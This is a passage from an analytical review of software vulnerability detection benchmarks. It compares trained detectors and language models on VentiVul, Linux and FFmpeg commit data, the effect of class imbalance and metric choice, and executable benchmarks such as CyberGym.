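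Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open-weight language models. All four were released before May 2025, which makes it less likely that they were trained on the fixes, but Lu and Lagaisse cannot rule this out because the models' full training data and cut-off dates are not public. Each model classified one function at a time with three prompts: a plain question, the question with worked examples, and a request to reason step by step.

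| Model | CDR, plain | CDR, examples | CDR, step by step | PACC, plain | PACC, examples | PACC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 34 | 7.5 | 23.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20 | 46 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 5.75 | 1.5 |

F1 ranged from 0.8% to 5.4%. Mistral with examples had the highest PACC, 5.75%, which is consistent with 15 correct pairs out of 261. Its 95% interval, about 3.5% to 9%, is too wide to tell whether Mistral was better than the best trained detectors, which had a PACC of 5.3%.

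A model can have an F1 near 3.9% without flagging every function. With the plain prompt, Qwen3 detected only 5% of the CVEs and had an F1 of 3.1%. Random flagging has a precision of 2% however many functions are flagged, so flagging a random 5% of them would give an F1 of about 2.8%. Qwen3 flagged few functions and did little better than chance.

No prompt worked best for every model. Worked examples raised Mistral's CDR from 20% to 46% and cut DeepSeek's from 34% to 7.5%.

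Some answers were also unreadable. Lu and Lagaisse scored the models once with these answers counted as wrong, as in the table, and once without them. For Qwen2.5-Coder reasoning step by step, excluding them raised F1 from 3.0% to 8.2% but PACC only from 1.5% to 1.7%. These figures would be consistent with about a tenth of its answers being unreadable and those about safe functions being counted as false alarms. With 50 safe functions for each vulnerable one, even a small share of such errors can outnumber the vulnerabilities correctly found.

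The first version of the study included stronger commercial models. On its 25 Linux pairs, GPT-5 and GPT-4o each flagged 14 of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5 classified both versions correctly in 6 pairs, a PACC of 24%, and GPT-4o did so in 5. GPT-4o was released well before the flaws became public and GPT-5 shortly after, so memorised fixes probably do not explain the scores. Chance could explain them, however, because a model that flagged each version at random 56% of the time would also get about 6 of 25 pairs right. The reported results omit the number of reversed pairs, which would help show whether the scores are due to chance.

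Lu and Lagaisse also gave GPT-5 whole files and asked it to name the vulnerable functions. It named 16, and only one was correct. GPT-5 had flagged 56% of the vulnerable functions when shown them one at a time, but it found only 4% when given the whole file. The added context did not help, perhaps because the prompt allowed the model to answer "none" for a whole file. A prompt that asked about each function separately might have given a different result.

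### Where the two projects disagree

Results on one project often did not predict results on the other. LineVul trained on BigVul found no vulnerabilities in Linux, so its Chromium PACC can be calculated from its overall score.

| Detector | CDR, Chromium | CDR, Linux | PACC, Chromium | PACC, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul (BigVul) | 76 | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| LineVul (ICVul) | 50 | 96 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
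| ReVeal (Juliet) | 64 | 63 | 0 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, plain prompt | 26 | 42 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

When trained on BigVul, LineVul detected 76 of the 100 Chromium CVEs and none of the 100 Linux ones. It had also detected none of the 20 Linux CVEs in the first version, which made it look useless. A benchmark built only from Chromium would have made it look promising. LineVul did better on Linux after training on ICVul.

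The differences in CDR are too large to be chance, but most of the differences in PACC could be. LineVul trained on ICVul classified 11 of 147 Chromium pairs and 3 of 116 Linux pairs correctly, which is too few to show that it does better on Chromium. The scores for single weakness types are even weaker evidence. The highest for a trained detector, 18% on CWE-472, would correspond to 2 correct pairs out of 11.

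LineVul may have learned to recognise Chromium's style. Chromium supplies 36% of the vulnerable entries in BigVul, and LineVul reads code as text, so it could have learned to associate the project's typical names and conventions with vulnerability. It flagged 63% of the vulnerable Chromium functions. Suppose it could not tell these from safe Chromium functions, and so flagged 63% of both, but flagged nothing in Linux. Its overall false positive rate would then match the one in the table if Chromium supplied about 28% of VentiVul's safe functions. False positive rates for each project would show whether this happened.

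Training on BigVul does not by itself prevent a detector from finding vulnerabilities in Linux. ReVeal, which was also trained on BigVul, detected 30 CVEs in total. At most 14 of them can have come from Chromium, so it found at least 16 in Linux.

### Do Linux and Chromium represent real use?

Recent vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium make good test samples in some respects. Millions of people rely on this code, its developers introduced the flaws unintentionally, and the fixes show where the flaws were. The samples are also too recent to be in the training data of older models. New flaws keep appearing, so researchers can replace the samples once newer models have trained on them.

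But VentiVul is new mainly because its vulnerabilities are recent. Chromium and Linux together supply 83% of the vulnerable functions that Chakraborty and colleagues at Waterloo took from BigVul. A detector's training on BigVul therefore includes a lot of code from both projects, so VentiVul does not test how well the detector works on unfamiliar software. In earlier experiments, recall fell by more than half on projects held out of training.

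The two projects also contain a narrow range of flaws. Of the 353 flaws in the October Chrome release, Arghire counts 163 as memory corruption and 125 as use-after-free, together about four fifths. Languages such as Python and Java largely prevent these mistakes by managing memory automatically. A company with a Python web application would worry more about SQL injection or missing permission checks, and VentiVul provides little information about either.

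Results on Linux and Chromium could understate or overstate how well a detector works on other code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using language models to find flaws in Chrome since 2023, starting with better fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails. The easy flaws may therefore be gone, and a detector might do better on a project that nobody has examined closely. But both codebases are public and famous, so language models have probably been trained on them and could do worse on code they have never seen.

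#### What a CVE means in each project

The word "vulnerable" means slightly different things in the two halves of VentiVul. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the CVE team is "overly cautious" and gives a CVE number to any bug fix that it identifies as a potential security issue. The documentation also says that many of these CVEs are irrelevant to any particular system. Lu and Lagaisse removed reports whose commit messages did not clearly concern security, at least in the first version, but their Linux samples may still include bugs that no attacker could use. A detector that correctly clears a function with such a bug would be scored as having missed a vulnerability.

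This policy may also have made the test task different from the training task. BigVul was compiled before the kernel's developers took over assigning the kernel's CVE numbers, so its Linux flaws were selected by different criteria. That could have contributed to LineVul's failure on Linux, though probably not enough to explain a score of zero.

#### Files with a known flaw

The Whole-File setting covers only files that contain a known vulnerability, but a team scanning a project does not know which files those are. Real-Vul counts about 244,000 functions in Chromium and Linux, 18 times as many as VentiVul. If LineVul trained on BigVul flagged safe functions everywhere at the rate it did in VentiVul, it would raise about 43,000 false alarms for its 92 correct ones, or roughly 470 per correct alarm, compared with 25 in VentiVul. The true number of false alarms could be lower if functions in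 other files look less like vulnerable ones, or higher because the projects have grown.

#### Functions presumed safe

Vulnerabilities discovered since 2025 have made the "safe" labels less reliable. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports about 500 CVEs per kernel release up to version 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Its AI system found one flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read local files.

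Many of these flaws must have been present in mid-2025, when the functions in VentiVul were current. According to TechSpot, most of the Linux flaws are minor or in obsolete code, so it is hard to say how many fall in VentiVul's files. If 1% of the presumed-safe functions had a flaw, VentiVul would have 131 more vulnerable functions. Flagging every function would then give an F1 of 5.7% instead of 3.9%, and the precision of LineVul trained on Devign would rise from 2% to 3%. The pair results would hardly change. Comparing the presumed-safe functions with the fixes of 2026 would give a better estimate of how many are flawed, and would take little work.

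The surge in AI-discovered vulnerabilities also complicates any update to the benchmark. If language models found most of the new CVEs, a test set built from those CVEs would over-represent the flaws that language models can find. The 2025 samples are less exposed to this bias because most of them predate the surge.

#### Functions without their surroundings

VentiVul's trained detectors and its four open-weight models classify functions in isolation. This can hide flaws such as CVE-2025-37777, the kernel vulnerability whose fix changed two functions in two files. Several parts of the kernel's file-sharing server can use a connection at once, so a counter records how many still need it. Before the fix, one function released a connection's network data without waiting for the counter to reach zero, and another part of the kernel could go on using that data. The fix moved the release into a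 second function, which frees the connection after its last user has finished. In isolation, the first function looks like many correct functions that close a socket and free some memory.

VentiVul's low scores therefore reflect the limits of both the models and their input. Qwen3-30B-A3B also ran with its extended "thinking" mode off. The results provide little evidence about current coding agents that can search a whole project, but better evidence about the trained detectors, which take single functions as input by design.

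#### Other languages, smaller projects and private code

Evidence from other programming languages is limited, but it suggests that results in C and C++ do not carry over directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) compared seven languages and found that the best language model's function-level accuracy ranged from 66% in Python to 81% in Go. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that models generally did better in C and JavaScript than in C++ and Python when a file had one vulnerability.

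Python was hard in both studies, but their samples differ from one language to another, so the languages themselves may not be the cause. The gap between C and C++ also matches the VentiVul results, where all four open-weight models detected more CVEs in Linux (mainly C) than in Chromium (mainly C++).

*Beyond Single Bugs* also tested files with several vulnerabilities, and every model did worse on them overall. In C, recall was as high as 94% with a single flaw and dropped steeply as flaws were added. A neglected project may have several flaws per file, so the expectation that detectors would do better on less audited code may be wrong.

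Larger multilingual tests are possible, since *MulVuln* (2025), which describes a multilingual detector, uses a dataset of 4,466 CVEs across C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. It calls multilingual detection relatively underexplored. A version of VentiVul with recent CVEs from these languages would show whether the low pair scores are specific to the two C and C++ projects.

Smaller projects are harder to use for testing detectors because each has few CVEs. Researchers could pool recent flaws from hundreds of them, but the mixture would be uneven and no single project would have enough samples for its own score. Private code is the largest gap. Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that company software may differ from open-source projects in coding practice, architecture and the mix of flaws. Outside researchers usually cannot see the fix commits for such software, so to evaluate a detector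 on its own code, a company would have to build a test from its own repair history.

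## How the choice of dataset changes which model looks best

Published comparisons of detectors differ in the share of vulnerable samples, the kind of safe samples, the decision threshold and the score, and changing any of these can change which detector ranks first. Finding the cause of a change in ranking requires varying them one at a time, which few researchers have done. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, using detectors that judge commits instead of functions.

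### Eight detectors on a million commits

A commit-level detector, also called a just-in-time vulnerability predictor, rates the risk of each change when a developer submits it, so reviewers can check the riskiest changes before they enter the code. Earlier studies had mostly trained and tested such detectors on commits that introduce or fix a vulnerability. A project cannot select its commits that way, because it learns only later which ones are related to a vulnerability. Nguyen's team therefore ran the same detectors on the same projects twice, once with only those commits and once with all of them.

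The team collected changes to C and C++ code in FFmpeg and Linux up to 24 September 2024, leaving out merges and edits to spacing or comments. This gave 88,178 commits for FFmpeg and 993,704 for Linux. The team took fix commits from two hand-labelled collections and from CVE records. For FFmpeg, it found the commits that introduced the flaws by tracing each fix's deleted lines back through the version history. For Linux, it used the developers' notes, since the kernel's guidelines recommend naming the faulty commit in a line that begins "Fixes:". It presumed all remaining commits were safe.

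The FFmpeg labels deserve less trust. Auditors have estimated the accuracy of Devign, one of the hand-labelled collections, at anywhere from 24% to 80%. The team also found a supposed fix in Devign that only edited a text file in the documentation.

The team sorted the commits that introduced a vulnerability by date and used the oldest 75% for training, the next 5% for validation and the newest 20% for testing. It assigned all other commits to these periods by date. The Linux test period has 922 commits that introduced a vulnerability, 1,691 that fixed one and about 157,000 others. Vulnerable commits therefore make up 35% of the selected test set, which leaves out the others, and 0.6% of the full one.

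Some of the eight detectors are very simple. LAPredict uses only the number of lines a commit adds. LR, a logistic regression, uses 14 measures of the commit, such as the number of files it touches and the author's experience. TLEL applies two layers of random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, to the same 14 measures. VCCFinder combines its own measures with the commit message. DeepJIT runs neural networks over the message and the changed code, JITFine combines the 14 measures with CodeBERT's representation of both, and SimCom averages a tree-based model with a network like DeepJIT. CodeJIT, a graph network, ran only on FFmpeg because building graphs for all the Linux commits would have taken too much computation.

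The table gives the Linux results. The scores are PR-AUC except in the last column, and the random row follows from the class sizes.

| Detector | Selected commits only | Trained on selected, tested on all | Trained and tested on all | ROC-AUC, trained and tested on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCom | 0.892 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.779 |
| JITFine | 0.885 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| TLEL | 0.829 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.787 |
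| DeepJIT | 0.823 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| VCCFinder | 0.809 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.588 |
| LR | 0.788 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.746 |
| LAPredict | 0.610 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.591 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.641 |
| Random ranking | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.5 |

#### What the 98% drop means

The detectors' average PR-AUC fell by 98%, from 0.805 on the selected commits to 0.016 on all commits. The score of a random ranking, which equals the share of vulnerable samples, also fell by 98%, from 0.35 to 0.006. The detectors therefore averaged 2.3 times the random score on the selected commits and 2.7 times on all commits.

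That comparison makes the result on the full set look too good, because a perfect detector would reach about 170 times the random score there but only 2.8 times on the selected commits. ROC-AUC is a better guide, since the proportion of vulnerable commits does not affect it. Its average fell from 0.853 on the selected commits to 0.641 on the full set, so the detectors got worse at ranking vulnerable commits above safe ones.

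A rough calculation can divide the fall in PR-AUC between the rarity of vulnerable commits and poorer ranking. If the detector's scores for vulnerable and safe commits follow two bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.853 corresponds to a PR-AUC of about 0.77 when 35% of commits are vulnerable and about 0.07 when 0.6% are. Rarity would then explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.07, and poorer ranking the further fall to 0.016. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to class imbalance, which fits the first part of the fall better than the second.

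The poorer ranking is probably related to the safe samples. One of the 14 measures records whether a commit fixes a defect, and the message of a fix commit often mentions the fix too. A detector can do well on the selected commits by learning that fixes are safe, but this doesn't help it much to tell a flawed new feature from a sound one. After training only on selected commits, the detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.681 on all commits. Three of JITFine's Linux scores in that experiment are identical to its FFmpeg scores, probably because of a copying error, but excluding JITFine only lowers the average to 0.676.

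#### How the order changed

On the selected commits, SimCom and JITFine scored almost the same on Linux, and JITFine was clearly first on FFmpeg (0.959, against 0.921 for SimCom). Testing the same trained detectors on all Linux commits moved LR from sixth of seven to first and dropped SimCom to a tie for fifth.

Retraining on all commits changed the order of the models again. SimCom scored highest at 0.031, followed by TLEL at 0.027, about five times the random score. JITFine and DeepJIT did no better than a random ranking. JITFine had scored 0.019 on the same test after training on selected commits, so the drop came from the new training data, which had 230 ordinary commits for every vulnerable one. Nguyen's team suggests that the networks learned to label every commit safe. The reported F1 of 0.011 is instead what a model would get by labeling every commit vulnerable, but the networks had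 learned nothing useful in either case.

The same pattern was milder on FFmpeg. When trained and tested on all commits, SimCom scored 0.134, TLEL 0.112 and JITFine 0.111, compared with about 0.025 for random guessing.

The paper's discussion names TLEL as the new leader, though SimCom has the higher PR-AUC on both projects. On Linux, TLEL leads on MCC (0.081) and ROC-AUC, and LR leads on F1 (0.039). Some of the leads on Linux are as small as 0.001, and the tables give no margins of error, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The drop in the two neural networks' scores is much too large to be noise.

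#### Rebalancing the training data

The team then tried five ways to make up for the rarity of vulnerable commits, changing only the training. Most did not help. Duplicating vulnerable FFmpeg commits lowered the average PR-AUC from 0.092 to 0.084. Two other methods work only on numerical measures, so the team used them on LAPredict, LR and TLEL. The average PR-AUC of these three was 0.082 with neither method, 0.084 with artificial vulnerable commits created by interpolation (SMOTE), and 0.080 with redundant safe commits removed. Focal loss, tried on two detectors, lowered SimCom's PR-AUC from 0.134 to 0.110 and DeepJIT's from 0.082 to 0.018, and left both with an F1 of zero.

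Randomly deleting safe commits until the classes were equal had a much larger effect, at least on Linux. It reduced the training set from 800,000 commits to about 7,000.

| Detector (Linux, all commits in the test) | PR-AUC before | PR-AUC after deletion | F1 after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT | 0.005 | 0.160 | 0.012 |
| JITFine | 0.005 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| VCCFinder | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
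| TLEL | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| SimCom | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| LR | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| LAPredict | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.024 |

Nguyen and colleagues call the gains from sampling marginal and inconsistent. That is a fair description of the average, but not of DeepJIT and JITFine, which both went from last place to the top two. Nguyen and colleagues compare DeepJIT's 0.160 with 0.062, the average of all seven detectors after deletion, but DeepJIT's own earlier score was 0.005. On FFmpeg, DeepJIT's PR-AUC also rose, from 0.082 to 0.237, but its ROC-AUC fell from 0.746 to 0.654, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

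DeepJIT is first in this table by PR-AUC but tied for last by F1, with a score of 0.012, the same as flagging every commit would give. It ranked many vulnerable commits near the top, but it scored nearly all commits above the warning threshold. A higher threshold, chosen on the validation set, might have raised its F1 without retraining.

### Four detectors trained on four datasets

Before testing on VentiVul, Lu and Lagaisse compared four function-level detectors in a more varied but less controlled experiment. They trained Devign, ReVeal, LineVul and VulBERTa separately on Juliet, the Devign data, BigVul and ICVul, then tested each of the 16 trained detectors on a fixed test set from all four datasets.

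The table shows F1 in per cent for ReVeal and LineVul. The number in brackets is recall minus the false positive rate, in percentage points, calculated from the printed scores. It is zero for a detector that cannot tell the classes apart.

| Detector (training data) | Tested on Juliet | Tested on Devign data | Tested on BigVul | Tested on ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal (Juliet) | 72.9 (57) | 57.0 (1) | 9.9 (−9) | 54.9 (−3) |
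| ReVeal (Devign) | 51.6 (7) | 63.8 (7) | 12.2 (9) | 48.9 (1) |
| ReVeal (BigVul) | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 23.6 (25) | 0.8 (0) |
| ReVeal (ICVul) | 42.6 (3) | 53.6 (0) | 9.1 (−5) | 58.2 (0 to 4) |
| LineVul (Juliet) | 94.5 (91) | 54.0 (1) | 10.7 (2) | 51.2 (0) |
| LineVul (Devign) | 53.1 (0) | 60.1 (31) | 9.3 (−11) | 55.9 (0) |
| LineVul (BigVul) | 0 (0) | 1.9 (0) | 91 (86) | 13.1 (−3) |
| LineVul (ICVul) | 31.3 (11) | 58.3 (0) | 11.8 (10) | 51.7 (0) |
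| Flagging everything | 54 (0) | 63 (0) | 11 (0) | 56 to 58 (0) |

LineVul has the highest F1 on Juliet and BigVul, while ReVeal beats it on the Devign data and ICVul. A reader might conclude that graph networks suit some kinds of code and transformers others.

ReVeal had a higher F1 than LineVul on both datasets, but the false positive rates do not support calling it the better detector. On Devign, ReVeal flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 90% of the safe ones, and its F1 of 63.8% is about what flagging everything would earn. LineVul flagged 55% of the vulnerable functions and 24% of the safe ones. It was much better at telling them apart, with an accuracy of 67% against ReVeal's 50%. On ICVul, neither model could tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. LineVul flagged 76% of both, and ReVeal flagged 95% of the vulnerable functions and more than 90% of the safe ones. ReVeal's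 6.5-point lead in F1 there came almost entirely from flagging more functions.

Accuracy is misleading on BigVul, where only 6% of functions are vulnerable. VulBERTa had an accuracy of 94.4%, Devign 94.1% and ReVeal 87.5%. F1 reverses the order, with ReVeal at 23.6%, Devign at 16.9% and VulBERTa at 0.2%. VulBERTa flagged almost no functions as vulnerable, and a model that flagged none would have an accuracy of about 94% on this dataset.

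LineVul's scores on BigVul also need some caution. They are whole numbers, unlike nearly all the others, and they cannot all be right. Given BigVul's share of vulnerable functions, a precision of 97% and a recall of 86% would give an accuracy of about 99%, but the reported accuracy is 96%.

#### Scores away from the training data

In the table's 24 results where training and test data come from different datasets, recall exceeds the false positive rate by at most 11 points. Many of the F1 scores still look respectable. For example, LineVul trained on the Devign data has an F1 of 55.9% on ICVul, higher than LineVul trained on ICVul itself, because it flagged 99% of the functions as vulnerable.

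F1 would also mislead someone choosing a training set. Tested on Juliet, LineVul has an F1 of 53.1% after training on the Devign data and 31.3% after training on ICVul. The version trained on Devign flagged about 95% of both the vulnerable and the safe functions. The version trained on ICVul flagged 22% of the vulnerable functions and 12% of the safe ones, so it had learned a little that carried over to Juliet.

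How often a detector raises a warning seems to depend partly on its training data. Detectors trained on BigVul flagged few functions in the other datasets, while LineVul trained on the Devign data, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable, flagged most functions in the other three. The share of vulnerable functions in the training data may explain part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because ReVeal adds artificial vulnerable samples to balance its training data and still flagged under 1% of functions outside BigVul.

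LineVul may have done so well on BigVul because CodeBERT, the model inside it, represents the dataset's vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions differently even before any training on vulnerabilities. Lu and Lagaisse projected CodeBERT's numerical representations onto a flat map with sides of length 1 and measured the distance between the centres of the two classes. It was 0.166 for BigVul and 0.007 for the Devign data. They suspect that BigVul's labelling method exaggerates the difference between its classes. The evidence is only suggestive, since such maps distort distances and a high score doesn't require early separation. Juliet's classes overlapped heavily, but LineVul still learned to tell them apart almost perfectly.

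Lu and Lagaisse say that their experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one factor, because the four datasets differ in size, balance, labelling and source. It does show that leading on one dataset is weak evidence that a model will lead on another. VentiVul is another example, since ReVeal had the higher F1 there when both detectors had trained on partly different functions from BigVul.

### Reversals from the class ratio and the threshold

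Changing only the share of vulnerable samples can change a score substantially. Nong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu, Chen and others in which one model's F1 differed by more than 36% between balanced and imbalanced versions of the same real-world data.

Such a shift reorders detectors when their flag rates differ, as happens with the models that Li and colleagues tested on BenchVul. The table shows F1 at two other prevalences, calculated from the models' measured recall and false positive rates on the balanced test, assuming that those rates stay the same.

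| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | F1, balanced | F1 at 6% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 82% | 40% | 74% | 20% | 4% |
| DiverseVul | 81% | 42% | 73% | 19% | 4% |
| BigVul | 99% | 88% | 69% | 13% | 2% |
| TitanVul | 56% | 10% | 67% | 36% | 10% |

The model trained on TitanVul ranks last of the four on the balanced test set and first on the other two sets. It outperforms the model trained on PrimeVul when fewer than about 35% of the functions are vulnerable.

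The usual remedy is to compare detectors under the same cap on the false positive rate, as VD-S does, so that their default thresholds don't affect the ranking. If the ranking still changes with the cap, the ROC curves cross, so one detector is better when false positives must be rare and the other when more are acceptable to find more vulnerabilities.

Language models that answer only yes or no have no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In AWS's test of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked eleventh by recall minus the false positive rate when the prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, but tied for fourth when the prompt required evidence that an attack would work. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from second to seventh with the same change. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with both prompts, which is stronger evidence of its lead on these samples than a single ranking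 would be.

### Reversals from the code itself

Testing tools that need no training can show whether the source of the test code alone changes their ranking. *Evaluating and comparing memory error vulnerability detectors* (2021) compared five such tools on two suites of 520 and 474 C and C++ programs. The tools look for memory errors by analysing a program's code, running it, or both. Results differed noticeably between the suites, and no tool was the most effective overall. Nong and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2021 study, describe the result as an inversion of the ranking and add that the artificial flaws were easier to find. In *An empirical study of memory vulnerability detection techniques*, Nong reports a best F1 of 87% on an artificially generated suite and 72% on one taken partly from real software.

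Training cannot explain this reversal, because the tools do not learn from examples. But the suites may also contain different mixes of flaw types, which can change the ranking even if the suites are equally realistic. Nong and Cai, in *A Preliminary Study on Open-Source Memory Vulnerability Detectors*, ran five tools on 520 programs with 14 categories of flaw and found that F1 ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the category. Suppose one tool finds every buffer overflow and no memory leaks, while another finds half of each. If 80% of the flaws in a suite are overflows and the rest are leaks, the first tool has a recall of 80% and the second 50%. If only 30% are overflows, the first tool's recall falls to 30%, while the second's stays at 50%. Publishing recall for each category would let readers reweight the results to match their own software.

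Similarly, no large language model was best on all four public benchmarks when Vasileios Kouliaridis and colleagues compared 11 of them, according to The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026). The benchmarks included Android apps, software for connected devices and blockchain contracts, and several models did well in particular areas. The researchers recommend choosing a model according to the type of software.

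That advice needs more support than the absence of an overall winner. If all 11 models were equally good and only luck separated them, the chance of one model leading on all four benchmarks would be 1 in 1,331, so a mixed result is expected even without specialisation. A model would show real specialisation if it led again on a second set of samples from the same kind of software. The paired tests described earlier suggest that many leads would not be repeated, since only 3 of 36 differences between neighbouring models were larger than chance could explain.

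### Which ranking to use

The right ranking depends on the decision someone has to make, and the Linux commit experiment shows how much the answers can differ. After safe commits were removed from the training data, six of the seven detectors had a ROC-AUC between 0.72 and 0.79. TLEL, which uses 14 simple measures, had the highest at 0.785, and DeepJIT had 0.769. A researcher comparing how well neural networks and decision trees separate flawed commits from sound ones would conclude that they are about equal.

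A kernel maintainer who can read only a small share of incoming commits should go by PR-AUC, which was 0.160 for DeepJIT and 0.026 for TLEL. Averaged over the list, about one in six of the commits DeepJIT ranked highest would be vulnerable, compared with one in 38 for TLEL and one in 170 for a random order. If the result holds up, the maintainer should prefer DeepJIT, even though the researcher sees no difference between the two models. The selected commits would not have helped the maintainer or the researcher, because they leave out most of the commits a maintainer has to read.

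Teams that want a tool to block changes automatically need a low rate of false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance. Neither area-under-the-curve metric measures this, and F1 at a default threshold can be high even when there are many false alarms. For these teams, the useful ranking is by recall at a capped false positive rate on all of the project's commits, as in VD-S. The Linux tables do not include this measure.

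A company with no labelled vulnerabilities of its own would be buying a detector that someone else has trained, so results on the training dataset are largely irrelevant to it. The 24 cross-dataset results above are closer to the company's situation, and they give no good reason to prefer either LineVul or ReVeal. The company most needs to know whether any detector beats flagging functions at random on unfamiliar code, and these two barely did, if at all.

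Balanced tests give the most relevant ranking for judging whether a detector can recognize a particular kind of flaw or detect that a repair has removed it. An engineer who wants a second opinion on a patch is already looking at one suspicious function, so the rarity of flaws in the rest of the project hardly matters. For this use, Grok 4.3 ranks ahead of GPT-5.2 on the paired results, although GPT-5.2 has the higher F1.

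## Benchmarks that run the code, and searches of live projects

A label taken from a fix commit depends on someone's reading of the code, and audits of such labels often disagree. Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by running the program. In an executable benchmark, they give an agent a whole project and count a finding only if the agent supplies an input that triggers the flaw.

Most of these benchmarks detect triggered flaws automatically with sanitizers, compiler options that add a check to each risky memory operation. When a check fails, the program stops and prints an error report. Compiled this way, `save_name` would stop at the `memcpy` whenever `len` exceeded 16, even if the extra bytes did no visible harm.

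Researchers also need real flaws and inputs that trigger them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers on sanitizer builds of open-source projects since 2016 and has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. For each one, it stores the input that caused the crash, called a proof of concept, and keeps checking whether the developers have fixed the flaw.

### One task from start to verdict

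*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects, built from the OSS-Fuzz archive. The median project has about 390,000 lines of code. In one task, the agent receives the source code of a program that reads image files, taken from just before the fix, along with a compiled copy of the program and a short description of the flaw. According to the description, one function mishandles a certain record in MNG images when the record is too short.

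The agent searches the source for the function, reads how it parses the file, and finds a valid sample image. It alters a copy of that image and runs the program on it, and nothing goes wrong. It alters the copy again, and this time the sanitizer reports a read past the end of a block of memory.

The benchmark runs the agent's file on the program from before and after the fix. To pass, the file must make the sanitizer stop the old version but not the repaired one. The second run helps tie the crash to the described flaw, because a file that also crashes the repaired program has probably triggered something else. The paired tests described earlier also use versions from before and after a fix, but a model only has to say whether each one is vulnerable. Claiming to see flaws everywhere doesn't help a model here, because it has to produce a file that triggers the flaw.

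The rule can also reject real discoveries. Wang and colleagues found 759 cases in which an agent's file crashed the repaired version. Of these files, 35 still crashed the newest version of the program and revealed nine previously unreported flaws. In 18 other cases, the developers' fix had been incomplete.

### The evidence ladder

Nong and colleagues use an "evidence ladder" to compare types of vulnerability data by how much each one proves. The table applies the ladder's main steps to `save_name`.

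| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A record in category CWE-120 | Somebody assigned the category | Which code is at fault |
| The label "vulnerable" on the function | Somebody judged the function vulnerable | Whether the judgement is right |
| The commit that adds the length check | A developer changed this code to deal with the flaw | Whether every changed line matters for security |
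| A 200-byte input that triggers the sanitizer | The overflow can happen in the tested program | Whether other inputs or routes also cause it |

Nong and colleagues graded 16 of 24 executable datasets as fully real-world, but only 1 of 41 code-sample datasets. They found independently checked labels in 23 of the 24 executable datasets, but in only 14 of the 36 code-sample datasets they could assess.

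The difference in realism is partly due to the grading rule, which excludes sets of single functions without their surrounding code from the top grade, even if their flaws are real.

Strong evidence takes a lot of work to collect because many known flaws have no public exploit or test. The benchmark that shrank from 448 CVEs to 23 started from about 2,500 sources, and its builders kept only the Python flaws with a working exploit that they could test automatically. Nong and colleagues also cite a study in which 78.9% of CVEs had no public proof of concept, and the existing reports left out roughly 30% of the information needed to reproduce the flaw. In another study they cite, 70.2% of CVE patches contained no test files. CyberGym is much larger than most executable benchmarks because OSS-Fuzz had already produced the crashing inputs.

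### CyberGym's scores since 2025

Wang and colleagues tested 11 language models in 2025. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of the described flaws. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks when it had more time to reason. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted users.

Anthropic also runs a search in which the model gets no description of a flaw. The search uses about 830 OSS-Fuzz entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program, from 228 projects. The model receives a fully patched build and an entry point, and it scores if it causes a memory-safety crash. The table gives percentages, combining the June figures with those for the September models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

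| Model | CyberGym, described flaw | CyberGym, any crash | Search without a description, any crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 95.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1 | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | n/a | n/a | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | n/a | n/a | 78.7 |

With 1,507 tasks, a score near 83% has a margin of error of about two points, so CyberGym cannot separate Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview. The last three models in the right-hand column are equally close. Anthropic dropped CyberGym in September because of "saturation". According to the research group Epoch AI, other security tests have the same problem. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar scores on benchmarks where both were near the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

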